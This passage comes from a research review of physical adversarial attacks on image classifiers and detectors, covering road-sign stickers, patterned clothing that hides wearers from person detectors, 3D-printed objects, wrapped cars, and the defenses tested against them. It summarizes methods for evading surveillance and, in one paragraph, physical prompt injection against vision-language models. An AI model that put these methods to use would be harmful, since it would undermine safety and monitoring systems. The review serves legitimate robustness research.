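There is less evidence from printed patches. Brown's team used an ordinary color printer and no printability penalty. When they placed the patch on a table with a banana, the network's output changed from "banana" with 97 percent confidence to "toaster" with 99 percent. The result is striking, but the team gives no success rate over many physical scenes. The printed patch also worked to some extent on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

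*Adversarial Patch* (2017) also describes disguised patches. One method keeps every value of the patch within a set L∞ distance of an innocent-looking design, so the attacker uses the defender's norm for camouflage. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later applied the earlier paper's method of optimizing against several networks at once to produce a ready-made set of patches for testing other models.

### Plain black and white stickers

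A plain sticker avoids the printing problem almost entirely, since any printer can produce solid black, which has no fine detail. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a position where the same plain rectangle would cause errors on different signs. They digitally pasted the stickers onto Street View pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. The rectangles' sides ranged from 5 to 50 percent of the sign's size. The attacker could see the classifier's predictions and confidence but not its internal workings.

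They tried one or two stickers in every combination of black and white. With the best position for each combination, the classifier misclassified the sign in 16 of 18 cases, labeling it "pedestrian crossing" in 15 of them. It still classified the yield sign correctly with one or two white stickers.

This evidence is limited because the classifier was again LISA-CNN, a weak model, and because Etim and Szefer chose the positions by searching on the same three pictures that they report. The study therefore doesn't show that the positions would work on a fourth sign. The best single black sticker measured 40 by 50 percent of the sign's dimensions, about a fifth of its area, so part of the effect may come from hiding the sign. The result does show that a patch can be harmful without an elaborate pattern, at least against a weak model.

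### Larger and newer models

Research on road signs kept using small models for years. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), lists 19 attacks, 14 of which use one or both of the image datasets that Eykholt's team used. None of the stop-sign or plain-sticker experiments above involved the recognition system of a production car.

An early objection concerned detectors, which find objects in a full scene instead of labeling a cropped picture. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that two common detectors still recognized the altered stop signs. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the same researchers soon managed to fool a detector, but only with large, visible changes to the sign.

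MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether sticker attacks also work on larger sign classifiers. They computed the stickers on GTSRB-CNN and tried them on four other networks. The last two in the table are transformers, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of a picture.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with stickers |
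|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 55.3% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 58.9% |

The attacker knew nothing about these four networks, so a white-box attack could well do more harm. MohajerAnsari and colleagues developed a training method that ties the networks' features to written descriptions of the signs, but it recovered only two to five percentage points. *Vision Transformers* (2025) also examines how patches made for older networks carry over to transformers, but only in digital images.

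Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, are also vulnerable to patches. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests models that draw a box around a person when asked to find one. They were no less vulnerable to white-box patch attacks than ordinary detectors. Some drew no box, while others drew a normal-looking box in the wrong place, which is harder to notice. The researchers optimized the patches to be printable but never printed them.

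An attacker may not need an optimized pattern. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put written instructions on objects where a model's camera would see them. They had no access to the ten models they attacked and didn't know what the user would ask. The attack succeeded in up to 98 percent of attempts and remained effective when distance, angle and light changed.

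*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch against models that turn camera pictures and spoken or written commands into robot movements. In a physical test without access to the model, the robot failed every task, though the researchers present this as a qualitative check. They also found that attacks carry over less well to physical scenes than to simulated ones, which they attribute to clutter, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion.

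Such results are hard to compare because every team photographs its patches under different conditions. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that simulated views and printing penalties help make a patch but don't settle how to evaluate it. The researchers therefore digitally reconstruct a real scene, keep one patch fixed in it, and vary the viewing conditions in a controlled way.

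## Patterned clothing, 3D-printed objects and wrapped vehicles

To make an adversarial pattern work on clothing, or on a solid object seen from all sides, an attacker has to simulate the surface as well as the view. A shirt folds as its wearer walks, and a camera may see the wearer from behind, whereas a sticker on a road sign stays flat and drivers see it roughly from the front. But the pattern can cover much more of its target than a sticker does.

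Most clothing attacks target person detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, gives the box a label and a confidence score, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. A hiding attack tries to make the detector miss a person. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that this is harder than changing a classifier's label because hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap with one person. If the pattern suppresses the best box, the detector uses another. YOLOv2, a fast detector that many of these experiments attack, scores 845 candidate boxes in a 416-by-416-pixel picture.

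### A board held in front of the body

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a pattern for a board about 40 centimeters square. They pasted it onto the middle of every person that YOLOv2 found in a set of pedestrian photographs, randomly varying its size, angle and brightness. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's highest remaining score, using the same penalties for fine detail and unprintable colors as the sticker attacks.

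YOLOv2 gives each box one score for containing any object and another for containing a person. Patches that lowered the object score worked best. With one pasted into test photographs, the detector found only 26 percent of the people it had found before, compared with 78 percent for a patch that lowered only the person score and 87 percent for a patch of random noise. The team also filmed people holding the patch printed on a board, which often hid them if they held it in the right place, but did not count how often.

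In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the side of the pasted patch was a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. If the box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 12 percent of the box. If the person is also half as tall as a square picture, the patch covers about 1 percent of the picture.

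### Cloth that folds

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the same method to compute a new pattern and printed it on a T-shirt. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18 percent of video frames.

To learn how cloth moves, they printed a checkerboard on another T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and used software to find the corners of the squares. Comparing the corners in two frames shows how far up to 128 points on the shirt have moved. A formula known as a thin plate spline estimates the movement of all the points in between:

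Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a point on the shirt with coordinates φ and ψ, Δ(p) is how far it moves in one direction, and the p̂ᵢ are the corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bends. A program fits a and c to the observed movement of the corners. The team then optimized a pattern to work on average over many such bends, as expectation over transformation does over views.

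They tested the printed shirts in 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore the pattern. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes. The shirt fooled YOLOv2 in 64 percent of indoor frames, 47 percent of outdoor frames, and 59 percent of frames with new people and places. The average was 57 percent, compared with 37 percent for a shirt designed without accounting for bends in the cloth.

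The pattern covered only the front of the shirt, which limited where it worked. It was effective up to about 20 degrees from head-on and 4 meters away, but much less effective at 30 degrees. Success also depended on posture, with a rate of 63 percent for a person running in place and 32 percent for one sitting down. The experiments also support the penalty on fine detail. Raising it from a low value to the one the team chose reduced the success rate in digital tests from 82 to 74 percent, but increased it in physical tests from 51 to 57 percent.

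Wu and colleagues put their patterns on sweatshirts, which left the face, hands and legs uncovered. In digital tests, their best pattern cut YOLOv2's average precision from 63.6 to 10.7. Average precision combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and a perfect score is 100. A plain grey patch cut it only to 48.0, so most of the drop came from the pattern, not from covering part of the body. When a person wore the sweatshirts, the best designs hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. This estimate is rough because it's based on about 40 photographs per design, taken from the front and back at ten places. The team doesn't report indoor and outdoor results separately.

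The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern was clearly much less effective in the physical world than in digital images. To find out why, the team laid small printed patterns on printed photographs of people and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" had no folds or fabric, yet the patterns fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than full-size posters did. The team concluded that most of the difference between digital and printed attacks comes from the camera's image processing, pixelation and compression.

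Wu's team also found that simulating folds with thin plate splines made their patterns worse, even in digital tests, and suggested that it made the optimization too difficult. This seems to contradict the T-shirt result, but the realism of the simulated folds may matter, since Xu's team fitted its bends to filmed cloth while Wu's team used random crumpling.

### A texture that works wherever the camera looks

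Covering a garment with copies of a patch doesn't fully solve the problem of viewing angle, because the camera usually sees parts of several copies instead of one whole copy. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured this effect digitally in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. They counted YOLOv2's results on the unaltered photographs as correct, which gave it an average precision of 100 percent. The whole patch designed by Thys and colleagues lowered this to 35 percent, while random pieces cut from a tiling of the same patch reduced it only to 83 percent.

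Their solution was a texture in which every piece of a certain size works on its own. They trained a network to turn a grid of random numbers into a texture, applying the same calculation everywhere so that no part of the texture is special. They then looked for a small block of input numbers that produces an especially effective texture. The block wraps around, so its right edge continues at its left edge and its bottom at its top. At each step, the program took a window at a random position, often crossing an edge, and adjusted the block to make that window's texture better at hiding people. Repeating the finished block produces a seamless texture for cloth of any size. Random pieces of this cloth cut YOLOv2's average precision to 36 percent, almost as low as the whole patch did.

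Three people wore the clothes and turned in a circle 2 meters from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Against YOLOv2, the attack's average success rate was 77 percent for a T-shirt, 89 percent for a dress and 29 percent for a skirt, so covering more of the body helped. The attack was weakest from the side, where less cloth faces the camera. The T-shirt's success rate fell from 79 percent at 1.6 meters to 26 percent at 7 meters. A shirt made for YOLOv2 never hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them.

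### Optimizing a solid object through a renderer

For a solid object, the attacker can simulate the whole shape. A 3D model consists of a mesh, which gives the shape, and a texture, a flat picture that the computer wraps around it. A renderer is a program that draws the model as a camera would see it. Athalye and colleagues used the fact that, for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

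picture = M·x + b

Here x is the texture, M maps texture pixels to their positions in the picture, and b is the background. The formula shows how changing a texture pixel would change the picture, so the program can adjust the texture directly. M and b depend on the pose, so the program recomputes them for each new one. It averages over 40 views per step.

In simulation, the team made 200 textures for 10 objects, with a randomly chosen false label as the target for each texture. Over 100 random poses of each object, the Inception-v3 classifier returned the false label 83.4 percent of the time on average and the correct label 1.1 percent of the time. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each from 100 viewpoints.

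| Printed object | False label | False label returned | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The team varied the lighting but gives no separate indoor and outdoor figures.

The altered texture covers the object's entire surface, so every visible part is altered, and the change takes up as much of the picture as the object does. Unlike a patch, the texture is meant to look much like the original, because the attack penalizes visible color changes. This brings it closer to the changes that pixel-norm certificates cover, but probably not close enough. If the turtle fills a third of a 224 by 224 picture, an L2 radius of 3 allows a root-mean-square change of only about 3.4 brightness steps across the turtle. By the team's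 measure of color difference, the solid objects needed changes about a hundred times as large as the flat pictures did.

### Rendering a clothed person

In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), Hu, Chu and colleagues applied the renderer approach to a T-shirt and trousers. Folds are hard to simulate because clothes are sewn from flat pieces. The front and back of a shirt meet at a seam but lie far apart on the flat texture, so stretching the texture moves colors to the wrong places, such as from the back onto a sleeve. The team made a second map in which joined edges touch, bent the pattern on that map, and looked up each color on the original pieces. They also deformed the simulated body and used 729 test colors on fabric to correct for color changes.

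The texture resembles ordinary camouflage cloth. A program changes the blotches by moving points on the texture. Each point has a fixed color that nearby pixels tend to take, so moving the points doesn't introduce new colors. In a survey of 93 people, the shirt scored 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness, close to the 5.05 that one of the ordinary textures received.

Three people turned in a circle 3 meters from the camera, again giving 192 frames. The clothes hid them from Faster R-CNN in 86 percent of frames. Clothes designed without the simulated deformation succeeded in only 19 percent, and random camouflage never did. This supports the view of Xu's team that modeling cloth is useful.

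| Clothing | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of a T-shirt (Xu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% |
| Front of a T-shirt (Xu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 42% |
| Repeating texture, T-shirt (Hu and colleagues, 2022) | YOLOv2 | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Repeating texture, T-shirt (Hu and colleagues, 2022) | Faster R-CNN | 91.2% | 94.8% |
| Camouflage shirt and trousers (Hu and colleagues, 2023) | Faster R-CNN | 86.5% | 85.4% |

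The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams counted successes differently. The 2022 test ignored any box whose overlap with the true box (the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together) was 0.5 or less. A detector could draw a "person" box around half of the wearer's body and still count as fooled. The 2023 paper ignored only boxes with an overlap below 0.1. In its simulations against Faster R-CNN, the repeating texture from 2022 succeeded 99.98 percent of the time under the 0.5 threshold but 21.73 percent under the 0.1 threshold. The camouflage succeeded more than 99 percent of the time under both. The table's high figures for the repeating texture therefore probably include many frames in which a surveillance system would still have reported a person.

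The shirt and trousers cover the body from every side except for the head, lower arms and feet. If the person is half as tall as a square picture, the clothing fills roughly 4 percent of it. On a 224 by 224 image, changing every value in that area by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 23, far beyond the certified radii of around 3. The area is also larger than the 2.4 percent square often used for patch certificates. Faster R-CNN failed to detect the wearer in most frames, although a detector could still use the uncovered face.

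### Newer clothing

Zhang and colleagues tested whether clothing also defeats defenses designed for patches, starting with an enlarged version of an ordinary patch. One defense caps unusually strong signals inside the detector. Against standard-size patches, which cover about 12 percent of a typical person's bounding box, it kept average precision above 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the undefended detector. The defense no longer helped when the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long and the patch covered about 26 percent of the box.

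They then optimized one shirt and one pair of trousers against several defended versions of Faster R-CNN at once, without trying to make the pattern look natural. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle. The attack succeeded in 96 percent of frames against the undefended detector and in at least 64 percent against each of nine defended ones, including one trained to resist small L∞ changes. They used the lenient overlap rule, so some of these successes may be partial detections. The paper's averages don't separate indoor and outdoor frames.

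Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, build camouflage from small tiles. Their program adjusts both the pattern on each tile and how the tiles are arranged, so that some of the effect may survive if a fold hides part of the cloth. It renders a clothed person in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. In digital tests, the average success rate was 86.2 percent across detectors from older models to YOLO26, a 2026 YOLO model. The team also made the clothes and found that they worked at various distances and angles.

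Adding a second kind of sensor may not stop such attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that affect images from both ordinary and heat-sensing cameras. Five volunteers wore them in groups of two to four, and the clothes evaded several detectors that combine the two kinds of image.

### Wrapped vehicles

Cars don't fold, so an attacker can optimize their paint much as Athalye's team optimized the turtle, but the pattern has to work over a much wider range of distances. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies two difficulties. A distant car fills few pixels, so each simulated view gives information about only a small part of the texture. Views from different angles can also require opposite changes to the same part. *Towards Universal Physical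 Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the pattern becomes concentrated in a few places and is weak on the sides of the car. Its method repeatedly hides parts of the texture during optimization, so the rest must work without them.

Some driving systems combine several cameras into one 3D picture of the surroundings. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) therefore calculates the target car's position relative to each camera and renders the car separately for each one. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends vehicle camouflage to driving models that work with both images and language.

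A wrapped car had its first public test outside academic research in August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern and drove it past a Flock camera, which reads license plates and identifies vehicles. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car.

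TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes the program Swearingen used to make the pattern. The program tests a design against detection software, changes the design if the software still recognizes the object, and learns from the result. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests and defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

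The demonstration suggests that computed patterns can affect a commercial system, which most of the academic experiments don't test. But Carscoops points out that it was a single test, and the video had not yet come out when the reports appeared. One drive past one camera gives no success rate for different distances, angles, speeds or lighting. Measuring how much of the effect came from the optimized pattern would require driving the same car past the camera repeatedly with no wrap and with an equally garish random wrap.

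## Whether models made robust in a pixel norm withstand stickers and patches

A pixel-norm certificate doesn't cover a typical sticker, but a network that resists small changes might still resist stickers better than an ordinary one. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested this with the eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers described above. They added these to digital images and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

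### Frames and stop-sign stickers

One of the two defenses they tested was adversarial training, which looks for network settings θ that do well on the worst picture within a distance ε of each training picture:

minimize over θ:  E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here L is the same kind of loss as in the sticker attacks, y is the right label, and E is the average over the training pictures. Finding the exact maximum would take far too long, so it is approximated by projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. The team set ε to 4 and 8 brightness steps, because training failed at 16. They also tried raising ε gradually, starting at 4 and doubling it in stages up to 32.

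The other defense was randomized smoothing, with σ at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and 1,000 noisy copies of each picture.

The undefended face network recognized ten people and named 98.9 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly. With the frames added, the smoothed versions' accuracy fell below 20 percent even against fairly weak attacks, and was often near zero. The best adversarially trained network was right less than 40 percent of the time against strong attacks and less than 70 percent of the time on unaltered faces.

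Both defenses did better on road signs. The table shows the best version of each, tested on 40 pictures of stop signs.

| Model | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.69% | 100% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, in stages up to 16 steps | 96.95% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.22% | 100% | 62.5% |

With so few pictures, each figure in the last column could be off by about 15 points. Most of the other adversarially trained versions were barely better than the undefended network.

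To check whether the training had failed, Wu and colleagues attacked models of the same kinds with the small changes they were meant to resist.

| Attack | Undefended | Norm-robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, L∞ change of 8 steps | 0% | 73.6% (adversarial training) |
| Faces, L2 change of 3 | 3.2% | 83.0% (smoothing, σ = 1) |
| Signs, L∞ change of 8 steps | 24.7% | 86.8% (adversarial training) |
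| Signs, L2 change of 1 | 25.8% | 76.1% (smoothing, σ = 0.5) |

The defenses clearly worked against those attacks, so failed training doesn't explain the results with stickers and frames.

### No certificate was broken

Adversarial training gives a measured accuracy under attack but no certificate. Smoothing can provide one, but with 1,000 noisy copies and the usual 99.9 percent confidence, the certified L2 radius is at most about 2.5σ. For the noisiest face model, that limit is 2.5, while changing each of the roughly 9,800 color values in the frames by 0.3 gives an L2 size of about 30. For the best sign model, the limit is about 0.6, and turning a single black pixel white has a size of 1.7. The wrong labels are therefore consistent with the proof by Cohen and Kolter's group, which covers only changes within the radius.

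The results show that robustness can fall quickly outside the radius, though how quickly seems to depend on the task. Smoothing may have done better on signs because the sign pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a sticker changes far fewer values. A 7 by 7 square with every value changed by 0.3 has an L2 size of 3.6, about an eighth of that for the frames. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the least noise did best against the stickers, while more noise generally gave better protection against the larger L2 attacks.

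The protection was also uneven against patches designed to work on many pictures. The table gives accuracy for patches covering different shares of the picture. Its last row is for the team's own defense.

| Model | Faces, 5% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Signs, 5% | Signs, 10% | Signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training, up to 16 steps | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
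| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 81.1% | 58.8% | 26.6% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 48.8% |
| Training on rectangles | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 72.3% |

Both norm-based defenses helped on signs at every size shown. On faces, all eight adversarially trained networks did worse than the undefended one against the smallest patch, so norm robustness can make a network more vulnerable to a patch, at least on one small dataset.

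### Training on adversarial rectangles

The team's own defense keeps the adversarial training procedure but changes the attack. The new attack places one rectangle on the picture and can greatly change the pixels inside it, instead of slightly altering the whole picture. The rectangles covered about 10 percent of a face picture and 5 percent of a sign picture.

Optimizing the rectangle's contents at every possible position would be too slow, so the program first slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture to find where it raises the loss most. It then fixes the rectangle there and runs projected gradient descent on the pixels inside it. A faster version calculates how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, adds up the squared sensitivities inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest totals, 30 for faces and 10 for signs.

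With the full search, the retrained network classified 90.5 percent of the stickered stop signs correctly, compared with 25 percent for the undefended one. Its accuracy on all unaltered signs fell from 98.69 to 92.51 percent. With the faster search, the network classified 84 percent of the stickered signs and 95.82 percent of the unaltered ones correctly. The defense also worked against eyeglass frames, triangles, circles and a heart, although the network had trained only on rectangles.

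Rectangle training works less well against larger patches. The face network in the table was 97 percent accurate against patches covering 15 percent of the picture, but only 24 percent accurate at 25 percent. The training also did almost nothing to protect face networks against faint changes to the whole picture. At an L∞ limit of 4 steps, the retrained face networks were between 0.4 and 3.4 percent accurate, compared with 1.7 percent for the undefended network. It did help on signs, raising accuracy at that limit from 62 percent to between 77 and 80 percent.

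Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, but that follows only if their simulated attacks were close to the strongest possible. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) points out that Wu and colleagues tested with patches made for many pictures at once, which are weaker than patches made for one picture. The 2020 paper's own method optimizes a patch's position and contents together during training.

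### Ready-made patches on larger networks

The face and sign networks were small, but later tests used ImageNet. *ImageNet-Patch* contains ten patches optimized on three older networks. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5 percent of the picture. The paper tests other networks on 5,000 test photographs with the patches pasted on, randomly rotated and shifted. The networks tested include three ResNet-50s that different groups had adversarially trained.

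| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Patch's target label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarially trained (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

The patches almost never made an adversarially trained network return the target label, but they still caused many errors. These networks lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy, compared with 20 to 28 for the three ordinary ones. But they were less accurate on clean pictures to begin with, and the undefended MobileNet got more patched pictures right than any adversarially trained network. A network trained on far more data did better than all six, with 83.8 percent accuracy on clean pictures and 77.4 percent with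 a patch.

The ordinary networks in this comparison differ from the robust ones in design as well as training. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) used three of the same patches to compare two ResNet-50 networks, one adversarially trained. They counted only pictures that a network classified correctly without a patch. The table gives the share of these that the network misclassified when a patch was added at a random position.

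| Patch | Side | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 pixels | 39% | 36% |
| Electric guitar | 50 pixels | 32% | 24% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 50 pixels | 33% | 21% |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 19% | 11% |
| Electric guitar | 25 pixels | 19% | 9% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 25 pixels | 18% | 10% |

Some robustness carries over here. Adversarial training roughly halved the errors from the smaller patches but protected less consistently against the larger ones. An attacker can regain some of this lost success by placing the patch better. When a separate network located the object and the large guitar patch was placed to cover as much of it as possible, the patch fooled the adversarially trained network on 30 percent of pictures instead of 24 percent.

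Testing a patch at a random position also reveals little about the worst position. The team tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with the patches placed at every second pixel of each picture. For 84 percent of pictures, the large plate patch caused an error in at least one position.

Both studies used transfer attacks, so the low rates for target labels don't show that these networks are immune.

Norm-based training may be most useful combined with patch training. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted person detectors to withstand patterned clothing as well as patches. They found that training on small changes to the whole picture gave some protection against patches, while training on patches alone gave poor protection against clothing. Doubling the size of the training patches made the detectors much less robust, perhaps because the patches hid too much of each object.

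Their method therefore makes two changes to every training picture. It places a patch at random on each object, divides the patch into smaller squares, and keeps the half of the squares to which the detector's error is most sensitive. It then adds a faint change of at most 4/255 to the whole picture. A Faster R-CNN detector trained this way had an average precision of 60.2 against the repeating clothing texture of 2022, 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defense, and 56.4 against the 2023 camouflage. So small-norm training can help against a physical attack even when the attack is far outside the norm limit.

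### The case against norm-bounded threat models

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether small-norm attacks matter for security. They found more than fifty papers on defenses that all assumed the attacker is given a randomly chosen picture and can change it only within a small Lp distance. Yet they couldn't find a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could detect. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video, because viewers will put up with it. Someone trying to get past a guarded face recognition checkpoint would prefer a disguise that also fools the guard.

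Their best-known example is the stop sign. Anyone who wants cars to miss one can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. As the team says, this argument also counts against carefully optimized stickers. The argument is weaker against adversarial clothing, since a person who wants to avoid detection by a camera may still need to look normal to passers-by.

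They also proposed a test they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary picture wrong. Any defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack more effective. For example, the adversarially trained face network that did best against the eyeglass frames misidentified more than 30 percent of unaltered faces, compared with about 1 percent for the undefended network.

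To show how narrow the usual rules are, the team attacked a model for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least a short distance from the strokes, so the digit remained easy to read. The model's accuracy fell to zero. Even a line drawn at random across the picture usually fooled the model within about six tries.

A second objection is that pixel norms are a poor measure of what people see. A slight rotation or shift barely changes how a small color picture looks, but can change the picture by more than 15 in L2, where the maximum is 55. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested the opposite case, in which a picture is close to the original in a norm but looks different. In the study, 399 people labeled small pictures. Some saw the originals,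 some saw pictures altered by attacks meant to look harmless, and others saw pictures with changes of similar size meant to mislead people as well as the network.

| Norm and pictures | Typical size of change | Originals | Meant to look harmless | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, color pictures | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
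| L∞, color pictures | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the original label. They show that the norm alone can't guarantee that a picture still looks the same, much as Tramèr's team later found. But the L∞ limit is about three times the common 8/255, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller limits might be safe. So the study is stronger evidence against large norm limits than against the small ones that current certificates reach on photographs.

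Researchers have also tried other measures of similarity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several with people's judgments of when a change becomes noticeable, and none matched well. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had more success with a distance computed inside a neural network, whose correlation with human perception was 0.94 on the attacks tested. But such a measure depends on the same kind of network whose robustness it is supposed to test, as Gilmer and colleagues had already warned.

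### The case for keeping them

The norm limit began as a deliberately simple test. Researchers can assume that a small enough change preserves the correct label, so they can test a model on any number of new pictures without labeling them by hand. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) also values the convenience of norms, but notes that some are better than others at preserving labels. He prefers L∞ because the other norms can place a digit closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself.

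Precise rules also let researchers compare methods. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still ranks new models by their accuracy at L∞ limits of 2/255 and 4/255. Gilmer and colleagues accept this advantage, but they note that the best solutions to the pixel-norm problem haven't carried over to other threat models. Later patch results suggest that this judgment is slightly too harsh, since some robustness did carry over, though too little and too irregularly for a norm score to replace a patch test.

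Failing a pixel-norm robustness test is more informative than passing one. Changes too small to notice preserve a picture's content, so if they can fool a model, so can any attacker who controls the whole image and only has to preserve its content. This argument doesn't apply to an attacker with a sticker, who can't alter the rest of the picture.

Small changes also resemble sensor noise, which shifts every pixel value a little. On a 224 by 224 color picture, an L2 certificate of radius 3 gives a modest guarantee against random noise of about two brightness steps per value. For noise alone, measuring accuracy on noisy pictures is more direct, because random noise is rarely the worst change of its size. Gilmer and colleagues recommend such tests.

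Cullen and colleagues warn that an operator who believes a certificate makes a model secure may not add other protections, even though a norm certificate is unlikely to cover something as simple as a rotation.

Goodfellow, a coauthor of Gilmer's paper, disagreed with part of it and argued there that the choice of model should depend on how often an attacker is likely to appear. The stop-sign results give a rough estimate of which model is best at each attack rate, if every error is equally harmful and the 40 test pictures are representative. The undefended network is best when fewer than about 1 in 80 signs carry adversarial stickers, smoothing is best from there up to about 1 in 10, and rectangle training is best above that.

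## Proving robustness by limiting how far a patch's influence reaches

Rectangle training did well against the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried, but a better attack could lower those figures, as happened with two older defenses. Both filter the picture before the classifier runs to try to remove any patch. Local gradient smoothing is the dimming filter described earlier. Digital watermarking calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's error and blanks out areas where many sensitive pixels lie close together. Chiang and colleagues attacked both defenses on ImageNet, placing patches only in the corners. The table gives accuracy under attack.

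| Filter | Side of patch | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker allows for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 52 pixels | 75% | 5% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 52 pixels | 49% | 8% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

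The attacker accounts for a filter by calculating how each pixel affects the filter and the network together. The dimming filter is smooth enough for this. The blanking step is harder because it either removes an area or leaves it alone, and a slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the outcome. For this step, Chiang's group calculated as if the picture were left unchanged, and this crude approximation was enough.

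On CIFAR-10, digital watermarking classified 59.3 percent of pictures correctly when they carried a 5 by 5 patch from an attacker who ignored its filter, but only 45.3 percent of unaltered pictures. The filter always removes something, and when there is no patch it removes useful detail. When the attacker accounted for the filter, accuracy on patched pictures fell to 15.6 percent.

Chiang's group therefore looked for a proof instead.

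### Interval bounds for a patch

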